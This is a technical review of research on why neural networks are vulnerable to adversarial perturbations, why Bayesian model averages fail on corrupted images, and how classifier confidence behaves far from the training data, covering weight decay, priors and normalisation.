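Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, called components, in which a dataset varies, ordered from most variance to least. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, and Melamed and colleagues found that the first 86 components hold 90% of the variance and the first 153 hold 95%. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image, and the corresponding numbers are 98 and 216.

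Both datasets are nearly flat, but the theorems assume exactly zero variation in the unused directions. The weights in a direction with a little variance receive some gradient and can slowly change.

Estimates of local dimension, which count the directions in which an image can vary while staying close to its nearest neighbours, are even lower than the PCA figures. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used three methods and got estimates of 13 to 38 for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. The gap suggests that images lie on a curved surface, or on many small flat pieces that point in different directions, rather than on a single flat subspace.

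### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Since the frozen weights keep their starting values, one remedy is to start them smaller. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, Melamed and colleagues prove that the off-subspace gradient is at most β·√(2kℓ/m), with the same probability as before. The standard choice is β = 1/√d. Dividing that β by √(2d), about 40 for 784 coordinates, lowers this bound to at most 1/√d, or 0.036. By the rough estimate above, cancelling an output of 1 would then take a step of length 28, the same length as the input itself.

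Shrinking every ŵᵢ makes the network less sensitive to large off-subspace perturbations as well as small ones, which a small slope at x₀ would not normally guarantee. An off-subspace perturbation z affects the network only through the products ŵᵢ·z, so if every ŵᵢ is 40 times smaller and the rest of the network is the same, z has to be exactly 40 times longer to have the same effect.

Weight decay achieves this during training, by shrinking every ŵᵢ as it shrank w2. With a penalty of ½λ·Σ‖wᵢ‖² and a learning rate of η, the factor for each step is 1 − ηλ, so after T steps

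ŵᵢ(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ · ŵᵢ(0)

The upper bound on the off-subspace gradient shrinks by the same factor, to (1 − ηλ)ᵀ·√(2kℓ/(md)).

The decay can be slow. One of the experiments below uses a learning rate of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.005, so ηλ is 0.0001. With these values, an unused weight still has 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. It takes about 37,000 steps to shrink 40-fold, which matches the 40-fold smaller start, and about 46,000 to shrink to 1%. Lowering the learning rate during training, as is common, slows the decay in proportion. Developers can therefore stop training a network that has reached perfect training accuracy while most of the random weight is still there. A Bayesian average, as with w2, would not shrink the unused weights at all.

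Removing these weights can also help on ordinary test data. If there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, the training examples cannot span every direction in which new examples vary, so some frozen weights affect ordinary predictions. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that shrinks the frozen weights in deep linear networks. The trained networks' test error eventually matched that of a linear model whose frozen weights the researchers had removed by hand.

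### What the experiments found

Melamed and colleagues trained networks on seven points evenly spaced along a line in the plane, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The networks had 100 hidden neurons, and training changed both layers, a case the theorems don't cover. After ordinary training, the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, passed close to the data, so a short step off the line could change the label. Dividing the starting weights by 3, or adding an L2 penalty, moved the boundary much further from the data in the direction perpendicular to the line. The same happened with a grid of 25 points on a plane in three dimensions, and with a five-layer network trained on the seven points.

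In a larger experiment, they trained three-layer networks on two datasets with exactly the flat structure the theorems require. One was random points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST projected onto its first 32 principal components. They then attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the loss. As they reduced the first layer's initial weights, the perturbation needed to flip a label grew, both for attacks restricted to the unused directions and for unrestricted attacks. It hardly changed for attacks restricted to the data subspace.

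We would expect that last result from the theory, since the weights inside the subspace come from the data. It also limits the remedy, because an attacker who gains nothing by leaving the subspace can still look for weaknesses inside it. The larger experiment varied only the starting weights, so the direct evidence for weight decay comes from the theorem and the small datasets.

### Training for longer, and data in separate clusters

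Haldar and colleagues object that in this setting the vulnerability disappears if training continues indefinitely. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights inside the subspace keep growing and the frozen ones become negligible by comparison.

This is correct, but a later result suggests that it takes too long to be of much use. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1, where the safest decision threshold is 0. Each neuron ends up active on only one of the points, after which a particular combination of its weight and bias never changes. These fixed combinations push the threshold away from 0. For almost all starting weights, the threshold's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), so halving it means squaring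 the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. By comparison, weight decay with ηλ = 0.0001 halves a frozen weight about every 6,900 steps.

The second objection from Haldar and colleagues is more damaging. In their model the data form several clusters, each with its own random offset, which can point in any direction, including at right angles to the variation within clusters. All members of a cluster share its offset, so the offset helps to predict their label, and training gives it weights that are learned from the data rather than frozen. A small change to the input in these directions can still flip the label, and the largest change needed to any one pixel tends to zero as the number of extra dimensions grows. In their simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay made the network only slightly more robust.

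They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increased the number of pixels without adding information. The wider the border, the smaller the perturbation needed to fool the network. Raising the image resolution had a similar effect on a classifier of dogs and churches, although the estimated local dimension hardly changed. These experiments support a link between extra dimensions and vulnerability, but they do not show that frozen weights cause it. The networks were convolutional, so they applied the same small filters at every position, and the filters applied to the border were also trained on the digit.

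### Curved data and deeper networks

Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem, and no general proof appears to have followed. Data on a circle shows the difficulty. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points lie in every direction from the centre, so every component of every weight vector receives some gradient. The horizontal direction leads off the circle at (1, 0) but runs along it at (0, 1), so there is no fixed set of unused weights for weight decay to remove.

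A more general version of the argument covers curved data and any architecture. An input's *tangent feature* is the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight. A small gradient step can move the weights only along combinations of the training inputs' tangent features. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) concludes that gradient training cannot correct errors that depend on any other direction. One example is a ReLU neuron that never learns because it is inactive on all the training data, but switches on for larger inputs. In the paper's experiments with networks trained on MNIST, printed digits and unseen letters had tangent features less like those of the training images, and the networks did worse on them. Weight decay would shrink the inactive neuron's weights, but in general the directions that training doesn't affect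 are combinations of weights across many layers, and there is no obvious reason why shrinking them towards zero would give a sensible answer.

Deeper layers offer partial support. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) states that the learned component of each layer's weights lies in the span of the inputs that the layer received during training, and that the rest is left over from random initialisation. In its experiment on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the directions to which the output was sensitive became more aligned with the data during training. However, the inputs to later layers change during training, so the component that training leaves unchanged may be small in those layers.

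Other work shows that larger networks are also vulnerable, but does not test this explanation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that a single short gradient step usually flips the output of a convolutional network with random weights and smooth activations, though training might remove that weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined a trained image classifier that was right on 94.78% of normal CIFAR-10 images and on none under attack. The set of inputs that the classifier assigned to a class had far more dimensions than the natural images of that class, which had about 10 by one measure.

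Weight decay may even do harm in deep networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay led vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 to represent images in fewer dimensions. Features then overlapped more, and the paper argues that attackers can exploit this overlap. This result does not contradict the theorem, because it concerns internal representations rather than unused input directions, but the two effects could offset each other in a real network.

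### When a quiet direction carries information

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which deleting unused input directions with PCA before training did not make image classifiers robust. This suggests that unused directions are not the main cause of adversarial examples. Haldar, Xing and colleagues suggest that some directions with little variance carry real information, which gradient descent learns too slowly.

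Their example is a classifier of birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. The presence of a beak distinguishes them, although it varies much less. A robust classifier would weight the beak heavily. In their linear models, the number of gradient steps needed to learn a low-variance direction grows with the square of the ratio between the spreads, so a direction with a tenth of another's spread takes about 100 times as many steps.

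They therefore trained image networks for far longer than usual. A network trained only on unaltered MNIST digits, using an optimiser that takes larger steps in flat directions, classified about 80% of test images correctly under a strong PGD attack. Earlier work had reported 3.5%. The gain disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a common rescaling of each layer's activity. The 80% figure needs checking with other kinds of attack, because PGD follows the gradient of the loss. In an extremely confident network, that gradient can be too small for a computer to represent, so PGD can fail even though adversarial examples exist.

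If this explanation is right, weight decay has the wrong effect on features like the beak. In the two-input example, the squared x1 values added up to S = 100, so the penalty left w1 at S/(S + λ), or 99%, of its best-fitting value. The same formula holds for each weight in a linear regression with uncorrelated inputs. With λ = 1, an input with S = 1 keeps half of its weight and one with S = 0.01 keeps 1%, however useful the input is for telling the classes apart.

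## Bayesian neural networks on corrupted images

Weight decay shrinks the weights on unused input directions, but a Bayesian model average leaves them as widely spread as they were under the prior. In the two-input example, this added a spread around the central prediction without making that prediction worse. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that in neural network image classifiers the central prediction can get worse too.

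Most researchers had expected the opposite. A single setting of the weights gives one arbitrary answer on an unusual input, while averaging over all the settings that fit the data should spread the probability across several answers. Several approximate Bayesian methods had beaten ordinary training on benchmarks of corrupted images, which seemed to confirm this. But these methods used rough approximations to save computation, and nobody had compared them with an accurate Bayesian average for a realistic network.

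### Sampling the posterior closely

No formula gives the Bayesian model average for a neural network, so researchers usually approximate it by drawing many weight settings from the posterior and averaging their predictions. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. In each round, it gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion in small steps, each of which requires the gradient over the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the final position, using a rule that makes the collected positions follow the posterior in the long run.

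Their main network was a ResNet-20, a convolutional image classifier with 20 layers, and they used 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. The prior on each weight was Gaussian with variance 1/5. One sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Three separate runs produced 720 usable samples and required computation equal to more than 60 million passes through the training set. Ordinary training of the same network took 500 passes.

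HMC is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. On a standard test of convergence, the three runs matched closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for test images but differed clearly on some individual weights. The samples therefore seem to represent the posterior's predictions well, though not every part of the weight space.

### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

The Bayesian average classified 89.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay, which approximates the MAP solution. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, which people can still recognise easily, the Bayesian average did worse, scoring 44% against 69% for the MAP solution.

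Pixelation was an especially bad case. It is one of many kinds of damage, including noise and blur, that the CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies at five intensities. Across all of them, the average lost its six-point lead and scored about the same as MAP (70.9% against 71.0%). A *deep ensemble*, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks (50 in this case), scored 77.0%. None of the networks were trained on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard practice that is hard to reconcile with Bayes' theorem, so the scores may not carry over to networks trained in the usual way.

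Izmailov and colleagues then studied smaller networks on MNIST digits and corrupted versions of them. The table gives results for a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The last column is an approximation to the Bayesian average that takes less compute.

| Test images | MAP | Bayesian average (HMC) | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
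| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

Convolutional networks had similar trouble. On bright or foggy digits, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Izmailov and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on cropped, greyscale images from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The convolutional Bayesian average was nearly 20 points less accurate than MAP. The weakness was common in these tests but not universal. With the fully connected network, all methods did about equally well on SVHN. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from another collection, STL-10, the Bayesian average beat MAP but not the ensemble.

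### Pixels that are always black

Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example. Suppose such a pixel has the value 0, and let w be the weight that connects it to some neuron in the first hidden layer. Let R stand for all the other weights in the network. Lemma 1 of Izmailov and colleagues states that if the prior treats w as independent of the rest, so that p(w, R) = p(w)·p(R), then

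p(w, R | D) = p(w)·p(R | D)

The lemma holds because the pixel is 0 in every training example, so w is always multiplied by 0 and the likelihood does not depend on it. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so it keeps the factor p(w) unchanged. The same happened to w2 in the two-input example, and the lemma shows that it also happens in a deep nonlinear network.

The MAP solution sets w to the value where the prior density is highest, which is 0 for the usual Gaussian. In a picture of the first-layer weights, the MAP solution shows clear structure in the middle and almost nothing at the edges, while a sample from the posterior looks like noise throughout.

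When noise gives the always-black pixels nonzero values, they don't affect the MAP network because their weights are 0. In a posterior sample, each of these pixels adds its value times a random weight to the neuron's input. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on MNIST, and one of their corruptions was noise with a standard deviation of 3. With 100 always-black pixels, the shift in a neuron's input would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3, easily enough to switch the neuron on or off.

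### Why the errors do not average out

In a linear model, the effects of the random weights cancel in the average because the weights are as likely to be negative as positive. This is why the average and the MAP solution agreed on the central prediction in the two-input example.

A ReLU unit prevents this cancellation because it passes on positive shifts and cuts off negative ones. For example, if a neuron's input on the clean image is −1, its output is 0. Adding random shifts with a standard deviation of 3 to that input raises the average output to about 0.76, but later layers learned to work with an output of 0 for that image.

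In a classifier, as a pixel that was always black in training gets brighter, its random contribution grows while the digit's contribution stays the same. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the random contribution clearly favours one class, then beyond some brightness the class predicted by a sampled ReLU network with bounded weights no longer depends on the rest of the image. Averaging many such predictions therefore cannot recover the digit.

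### Linear dependencies among the inputs

An always-black pixel is the simplest case of a *linear dependency*, a weighted sum of the inputs that has the same value in every training example. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for instance, the training data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights affects the output only when the pixels differ.

Proposition 2 of Izmailov and colleagues covers all such dependencies in fully connected networks. It assumes independent Gaussian priors with the same variance on the first-layer weights and biases. The proof rotates the input coordinates so that the combination of inputs that is always 0 becomes a single coordinate. Rotation leaves this prior unchanged, so Lemma 1 applies to the weight on the new coordinate. The posterior for the corresponding combination of weights is again the prior, while MAP sets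 that combination to 0. Treating the bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1 extends the result to combinations of inputs that are constant but not zero.

In a convolutional layer, an always-black corner is harmless in itself because each filter also learns from the middle of the image. But each filter receives only small patches, 5 × 5 pixels in these networks, and the pixel values in those patches can also be linearly dependent. If they are, the same result holds for combinations of filter weights.

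Real images rarely satisfy a dependency exactly, so Izmailov and colleagues checked whether near-dependencies behave the same way. They projected the first-layer weights onto the principal components of MNIST. Along components with little variance, the posterior samples were distributed almost exactly like the prior, and the MAP weights were close to 0. They then added noise to test images. Noise along the 50 components with the least variance badly hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected MAP. The two methods were about equally robust to noise along the 50 components with the most variance.

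This also explains why the type of corruption matters. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction and breaks all the dependencies. Shifting a digit sideways leaves its 5 × 5 patches mostly unchanged, and the convolutional Bayesian average performed well on shifted digits.

Very small training sets provide a further check, because ordinary test images then vary in many directions that the training images leave unconstrained. With 50 MNIST training images, the fully connected Bayesian average scored 53.4% on ordinary test images and MAP scored 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both scored about 90%. So the mechanism can operate on uncorrupted images if they vary in a direction in which the training images did not.

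Deeper layers can have the same problem. If a hidden neuron outputs 0 on all the training images, it acts as an always-black pixel for the next layer. A corruption that activates the neuron then lets its random outgoing weights affect that layer. Izmailov and colleagues derive this but do not measure how often it happens.

### Why cheaper methods escape

The members of a deep ensemble are approximate MAP solutions, so they and their average have small weights on the unused directions. Two other popular methods, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout, are also close to MAP. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training, when weight decay has already shrunk the unused ones. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and averages its predictions over random choices of which units to switch off.

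Mean-field variational inference avoids this problem for a different reason. It approximates the posterior with the closest distribution in which all weights are independent. In the example of two equal pixels, the true posterior constrains the sum of the weights tightly but their difference only loosely. Independent weights can keep the sum tight only if both weights are nearly certain, which makes their difference nearly certain too. This error makes the approximation more robust. It is still vulnerable to changes in a pixel whose value is exactly 0 throughout training, because it can reproduce the prior for a single weight.

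In the table above, mean-field inference beat HMC on every corruption, and it also beat MAP on brightness, stripe and edges. Good results on corrupted images from approximate methods like mean-field inference are therefore not evidence that an exact Bayesian average would be robust.

Weight decay explains only part of MAP's advantage. SGD without weight decay remained competitive on corrupted MNIST, because networks usually start from small weights and the unused ones stay small. When Izmailov and colleagues started the fully connected network from larger weights, also without weight decay, it became less robust to most corruptions.

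### Changing the prior

If the posterior copies the prior in unused directions, a modeller can make the prior narrow in exactly those directions. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov for the first layer. After centring the inputs, it draws each neuron's weights from

N(0, a·Σ + ε·I)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, a sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a principal component with variance s², the prior variance of the weights is a·s² + ε. In a direction that never varies it is only ε. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For a convolutional network, Σ is the covariance of the patches.

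With this prior, the Bayesian average became competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The largest gains were on noisy images and on images from other collections. For the convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

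The average still did worse than MAP on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior did not significantly improve accuracy on bright or foggy digits and slightly reduced it on striped ones. Brightness and fog raise the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by c, a filter's output changes everywhere by c times the sum of the filter's weights. If that sum is strongly negative, the following ReLU can output 0 across the whole image and erase the feature. A second prior, which also pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards 0, greatly improved accuracy on bright and foggy digits but did not help with Gaussian noise.

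EmpCov also assumes that directions with little variance are unimportant. It gives a feature with a tenth of another's spread about a hundredth of the prior variance. But in the previous section's example of birds and insects, the presence of a beak varied little and was decisive. EmpCov can also do harm when a misleading feature varies a lot. In one test, ten high-variance pixels revealed the correct label in every training image but not in the test images. EmpCov allowed large weights on those pixels, and the fully connected network scored 87.0%, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary prior.

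Heavier-tailed priors were a natural alternative, because the weights of networks trained by SGD have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Izmailov and colleagues tried several, including Laplace and Student-t priors. Some helped with particular corruptions, but none matched MAP on every corruption, and all did poorly with Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. This may be because Lemma 1 holds for any prior under which w is independent of the other weights, so changing the prior's shape only changes the distribution from which the unused weights are drawn.

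*Cold posteriors* narrow the whole distribution. They replace the posterior with

(p(D | W)·p(W))^(1/T)

rescaled so that it integrates to 1, where the temperature T is below 1. In an unused direction with a Gaussian prior, this multiplies the standard deviation by √T, so a temperature of 0.01 reduces it to a tenth. As T approaches 0, the distribution closes in on the MAP solution. As one would expect, cold posteriors improved accuracy on noisy images. However, they gave little or no improvement on average over all corruptions, made some MNIST corruptions worse, and substantially reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

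### Was the prior at fault?

A defender of Bayesian averaging can reply that the calculation was correct and the prior was wrong. An independent Gaussian on every weight amounts to a belief that corner pixels probably affect what digit an image shows. If that were true, the average would minimise expected squared error. The gains from EmpCov support this reply, since it changed only the prior.

The reply also shows that optimising and averaging use the same prior very differently. MAP depends on where the density peaks. For 100 unused weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the peak is at 0, but a weight vector drawn from that prior has a length close to 1 and is almost never shorter than 0.7, so the MAP solution is very untypical of the prior. In effect, MAP treats unused inputs as having no influence, while averaging gives them a random influence. Having no influence is much closer to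 the truth for the corners of a digit image, but MAP would do just as badly as averaging if the prior peaked in the wrong place.

A modeller who accepts that the prior was at fault still has to find a better one, and clean data don't help with the part of the prior that matters on corrupted images. Any prior on the weight of an always-black pixel gives the same predictions on images where the pixel is black. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues defended the standard Gaussian prior because performance was good over a wide range of prior variances and changed little with other prior shapes. They concluded that architecture matters more than the prior on the weights. Their evidence came from ordinary test data, where the weights on unused inputs have no effect. The two special priors worked because their designers had analysed which corruptions did the damage, and each worked mainly on those corruptions.

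### Weight priors in overparametrised networks

Later research has found prior-like weights well beyond the first layer. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, studied *overparametrised* networks, which have more neurons than they need to represent a given function. They approximated the posterior near a good solution by a Gaussian. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training inputs with respect to the weights. In any direction z with J·z = 0, a small change to the weights leaves those outputs the same, and the posterior variance equals the prior variance. Kobialka and colleagues call this *prior conformity*.

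They tested it with up to 10 million posterior samples from networks with four hidden layers. Individual weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. The weights remained correlated in complicated ways, so prior-like distributions did not mean that the network had ignored its data. Kobialka and colleagues recommend the ordinary Gaussian prior, partly because it respects many of these networks' symmetries.

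Much of the extra freedom in bigger networks is harmless, so these results need not mean that bigger networks suffer more from random weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where a redundant neuron can produce part of another neuron's output. Suppose one neuron with input and output weights of 1 computes ReLU(x). Two neurons can replace it, one with both weights equal to √0.3 and the other with both equal to √0.7. Their outputs add up to 0.3·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(x) = ReLU(x), and the sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases, so neither the data nor an L2 penalty can determine how the output is split between neurons. This uncertainty about the weights persists even with unlimited data, but it doesn't affect the prediction for any input, however unusual.

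The weight on an always-black pixel is different, because it has no effect on the training images but does affect a corrupted one. Rügamer excludes this case by assuming that the possible inputs fill a region with no flat directions, and sets distribution shift aside. The matrix J of Kobialka and colleagues covers only training inputs, so the directions it leaves free include both harmless ones and those that caused failures on corrupted images. Counting prior-like weights therefore cannot predict how robust a network will be. A prediction would require checking which free directions change the output on the unusual inputs.

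## How confident classifiers are far from their training data

A wrong answer on an unusual input does less harm if it comes with low confidence, because a person or a second system can then check it. Two results seem to conflict on whether confidence falls on such inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU classifier almost always approaches 100% as an input grows without limit. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on real datasets move towards a constant, cautious output as the inputs become more unusual.

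### Why confidence approaches 100% along a ray

A classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_r(x))

where the sum runs over all classes. The *confidence* is the largest of these probabilities. It depends only on the gaps between scores, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

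Now multiply an input x by a growing number t, so that t·x moves away from the origin along a ray. As in regression, the outputs of a ReLU network eventually become straight lines along such a ray, so from some point on the scores are

f_k(t·x) = t·(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of the others at a steady rate, and its probability tends to 1.

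For example, if there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.5t, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)). It rises from 62% at t = 1 to 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20, even though the input has not become more typical of the winning class.

The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks. It fails only if the scores of two classes have the same slope once they have become straight lines, for instance because every hidden neuron outputs zero and the scores are constant. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network.

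*Temperature scaling*, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. With a constant of 10, the gap in the example becomes 0.05t, so the confidence still approaches 100% as t grows, but it reaches 99.3% at t = 100 instead of t = 10.

By contrast, a *radial basis function* (RBF) network gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all the training inputs. Each class's score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), one for each training input x_i. Far from the training inputs, every term is close to 0, so the scores are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for this to happen. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every probability is within one percentage point of 10% once the nearest training input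 is 2.2 units away.

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until a trained network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but clipping them to that range still left at least 98.7% of the images with a confidence above 95%. They trained all of these networks with weight decay because it was already known to reduce overconfidence.

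### The drift towards a constant guess

Kang and colleagues compared predictions with the *optimal constant solution*, the prediction that minimises average training loss among all those that ignore the input. For a classifier trained with *cross-entropy*, the usual loss, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%.

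They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, which included corrupted photographs, drawings and sketches of familiar objects, unfamiliar subtypes of animals, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. They trained some networks with cross-entropy, some to minimise the squared error of predicted rewards, and some to predict a mean and a standard deviation for a continuous quantity such as age.

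The *OOD score* measures how unusual each test set was. It came from a simple classifier trained to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from a separate pretrained network. The score is the average probability the classifier assigned to test inputs being from the test set, so it is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

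They measured the distance between the predictions and the constant guess with KL divergence, or with squared error for the reward models. With ten equally common classes, a prediction of 100% for one class is 2.30 nats from the constant guess, and a prediction of 55% for one class and 5% for each of the others is 0.63 nats away. The distance generally fell as the OOD score rose, for all three losses and both kinds of network.

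The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the OOD score measures whether inputs can be distinguished from the training data, not whether they are hard to classify. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set made up of one common type of training image would get a high score, even though the network would handle it well. Second, for the product reviews, they kept only the shifted examples that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they make mistakes, so this choice probably exaggerated the drift on that dataset.

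### Shrinking features and the role of bias terms

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix, adds fixed numbers called bias terms and applies an activation function. In the trained networks, the weight matrices responded strongly to only a few directions, mostly those in which the features of training images lay. The features of unusual images lay less in those directions, so the product was smaller, and the signal shrank further with each layer. For instance, if each of five layers passes on 60% as much signal as it would for a training image, the signal at the end is only about 8% of what a training image would produce.

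The output then depends mainly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. To isolate their effect, Kang and colleagues replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, and the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

They also give a partial proof for two-class ReLU networks. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, gradient descent with very small steps produces weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction. Features that miss this direction in any layer result in a small final output. Any bias term in the last layer ends up proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. When the two classes are equally common among those examples, the bias favours neither class.

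The networks that predicted a mean and a standard deviation gave larger standard deviations on unusual inputs, as the constant solution requires. A simpler explanation, that outputs just get smaller on unusual inputs, would account for more equal softmax probabilities but not for these larger standard deviations.

### How both results can be true

The two results concern different kinds of unusual input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by t multiplies the features in every layer by t. An input in an unfamiliar direction may produce weak features at normal brightness, but scaling it up enough makes them strong. Suppose a noise image produces a gap of 0.5 between the logits of two classes. The classifier's confidence is then 62%, which fits what Kang and colleagues observed. A confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of about 6.9, which the same image produces when made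 14 times larger in brightness. The partial proof by Kang and colleagues does not cover such scaling because it limits the length of the inputs.

Rocha and colleagues similarly conclude that each result is correct in its own setting. In neither case does the network compute the true rule.

Confidence on unfamiliar inputs often stays well above 10%, the level of an even guess among ten classes. When Hein and colleagues tested unscaled images, the MNIST network's average confidence fell from 99.1% on digits to 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on noise. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 94.9% on its own test images to 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of other objects, but was higher on noise, at 82.5%.

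Adversarial inputs are an exception. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant guess, even though the altered digits had a higher OOD score. The features also grew larger in every layer, possibly because the alteration aligned them with the weights. Hein and colleagues made small adversarial changes to noise images, which still looked like noise afterwards, and the average confidence rose to about 100% on all four datasets they tried.

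Ordinary corruptions can break the pattern too. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions drifted towards the constant guess on blurred images but away from it on images with impulse noise. It predicted higher ages for the noisier images, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

The theorem does not apply to many current networks because they contain *layer normalisation*, which rescales each input's features within a layer to a standard mean and spread. This cancels the effect of making the input larger. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained on regression problems. They proved that one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average output over random starting weights within a fixed limit for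 every input. They also constructed training sets for which this average grows without limit in ReLU networks that lack layer normalisation.

The guarantee depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that some normalised networks have weight settings that fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

Even with a limit on its scores, a classifier can be very confident far from its training data. If the gap between two classes' scores levels off at 7, the classifier is still 99.9% confident however far away the input is. Batch normalisation doesn't limit the scores, because after training it rescales features by fixed averages from the training data.

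### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed adding artificial noise images to the training set, with a penalty on confident predictions for them. The training loss becomes

(average cross-entropy on real images) + λ·(average log of the highest probability on noise images)

and the second term is smallest when all classes have equal probability. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred them and restored the contrast. A stronger version applies the penalty to the worst case near each noise image, which an adversarial search finds during training.

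The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The constant guess would be 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
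| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

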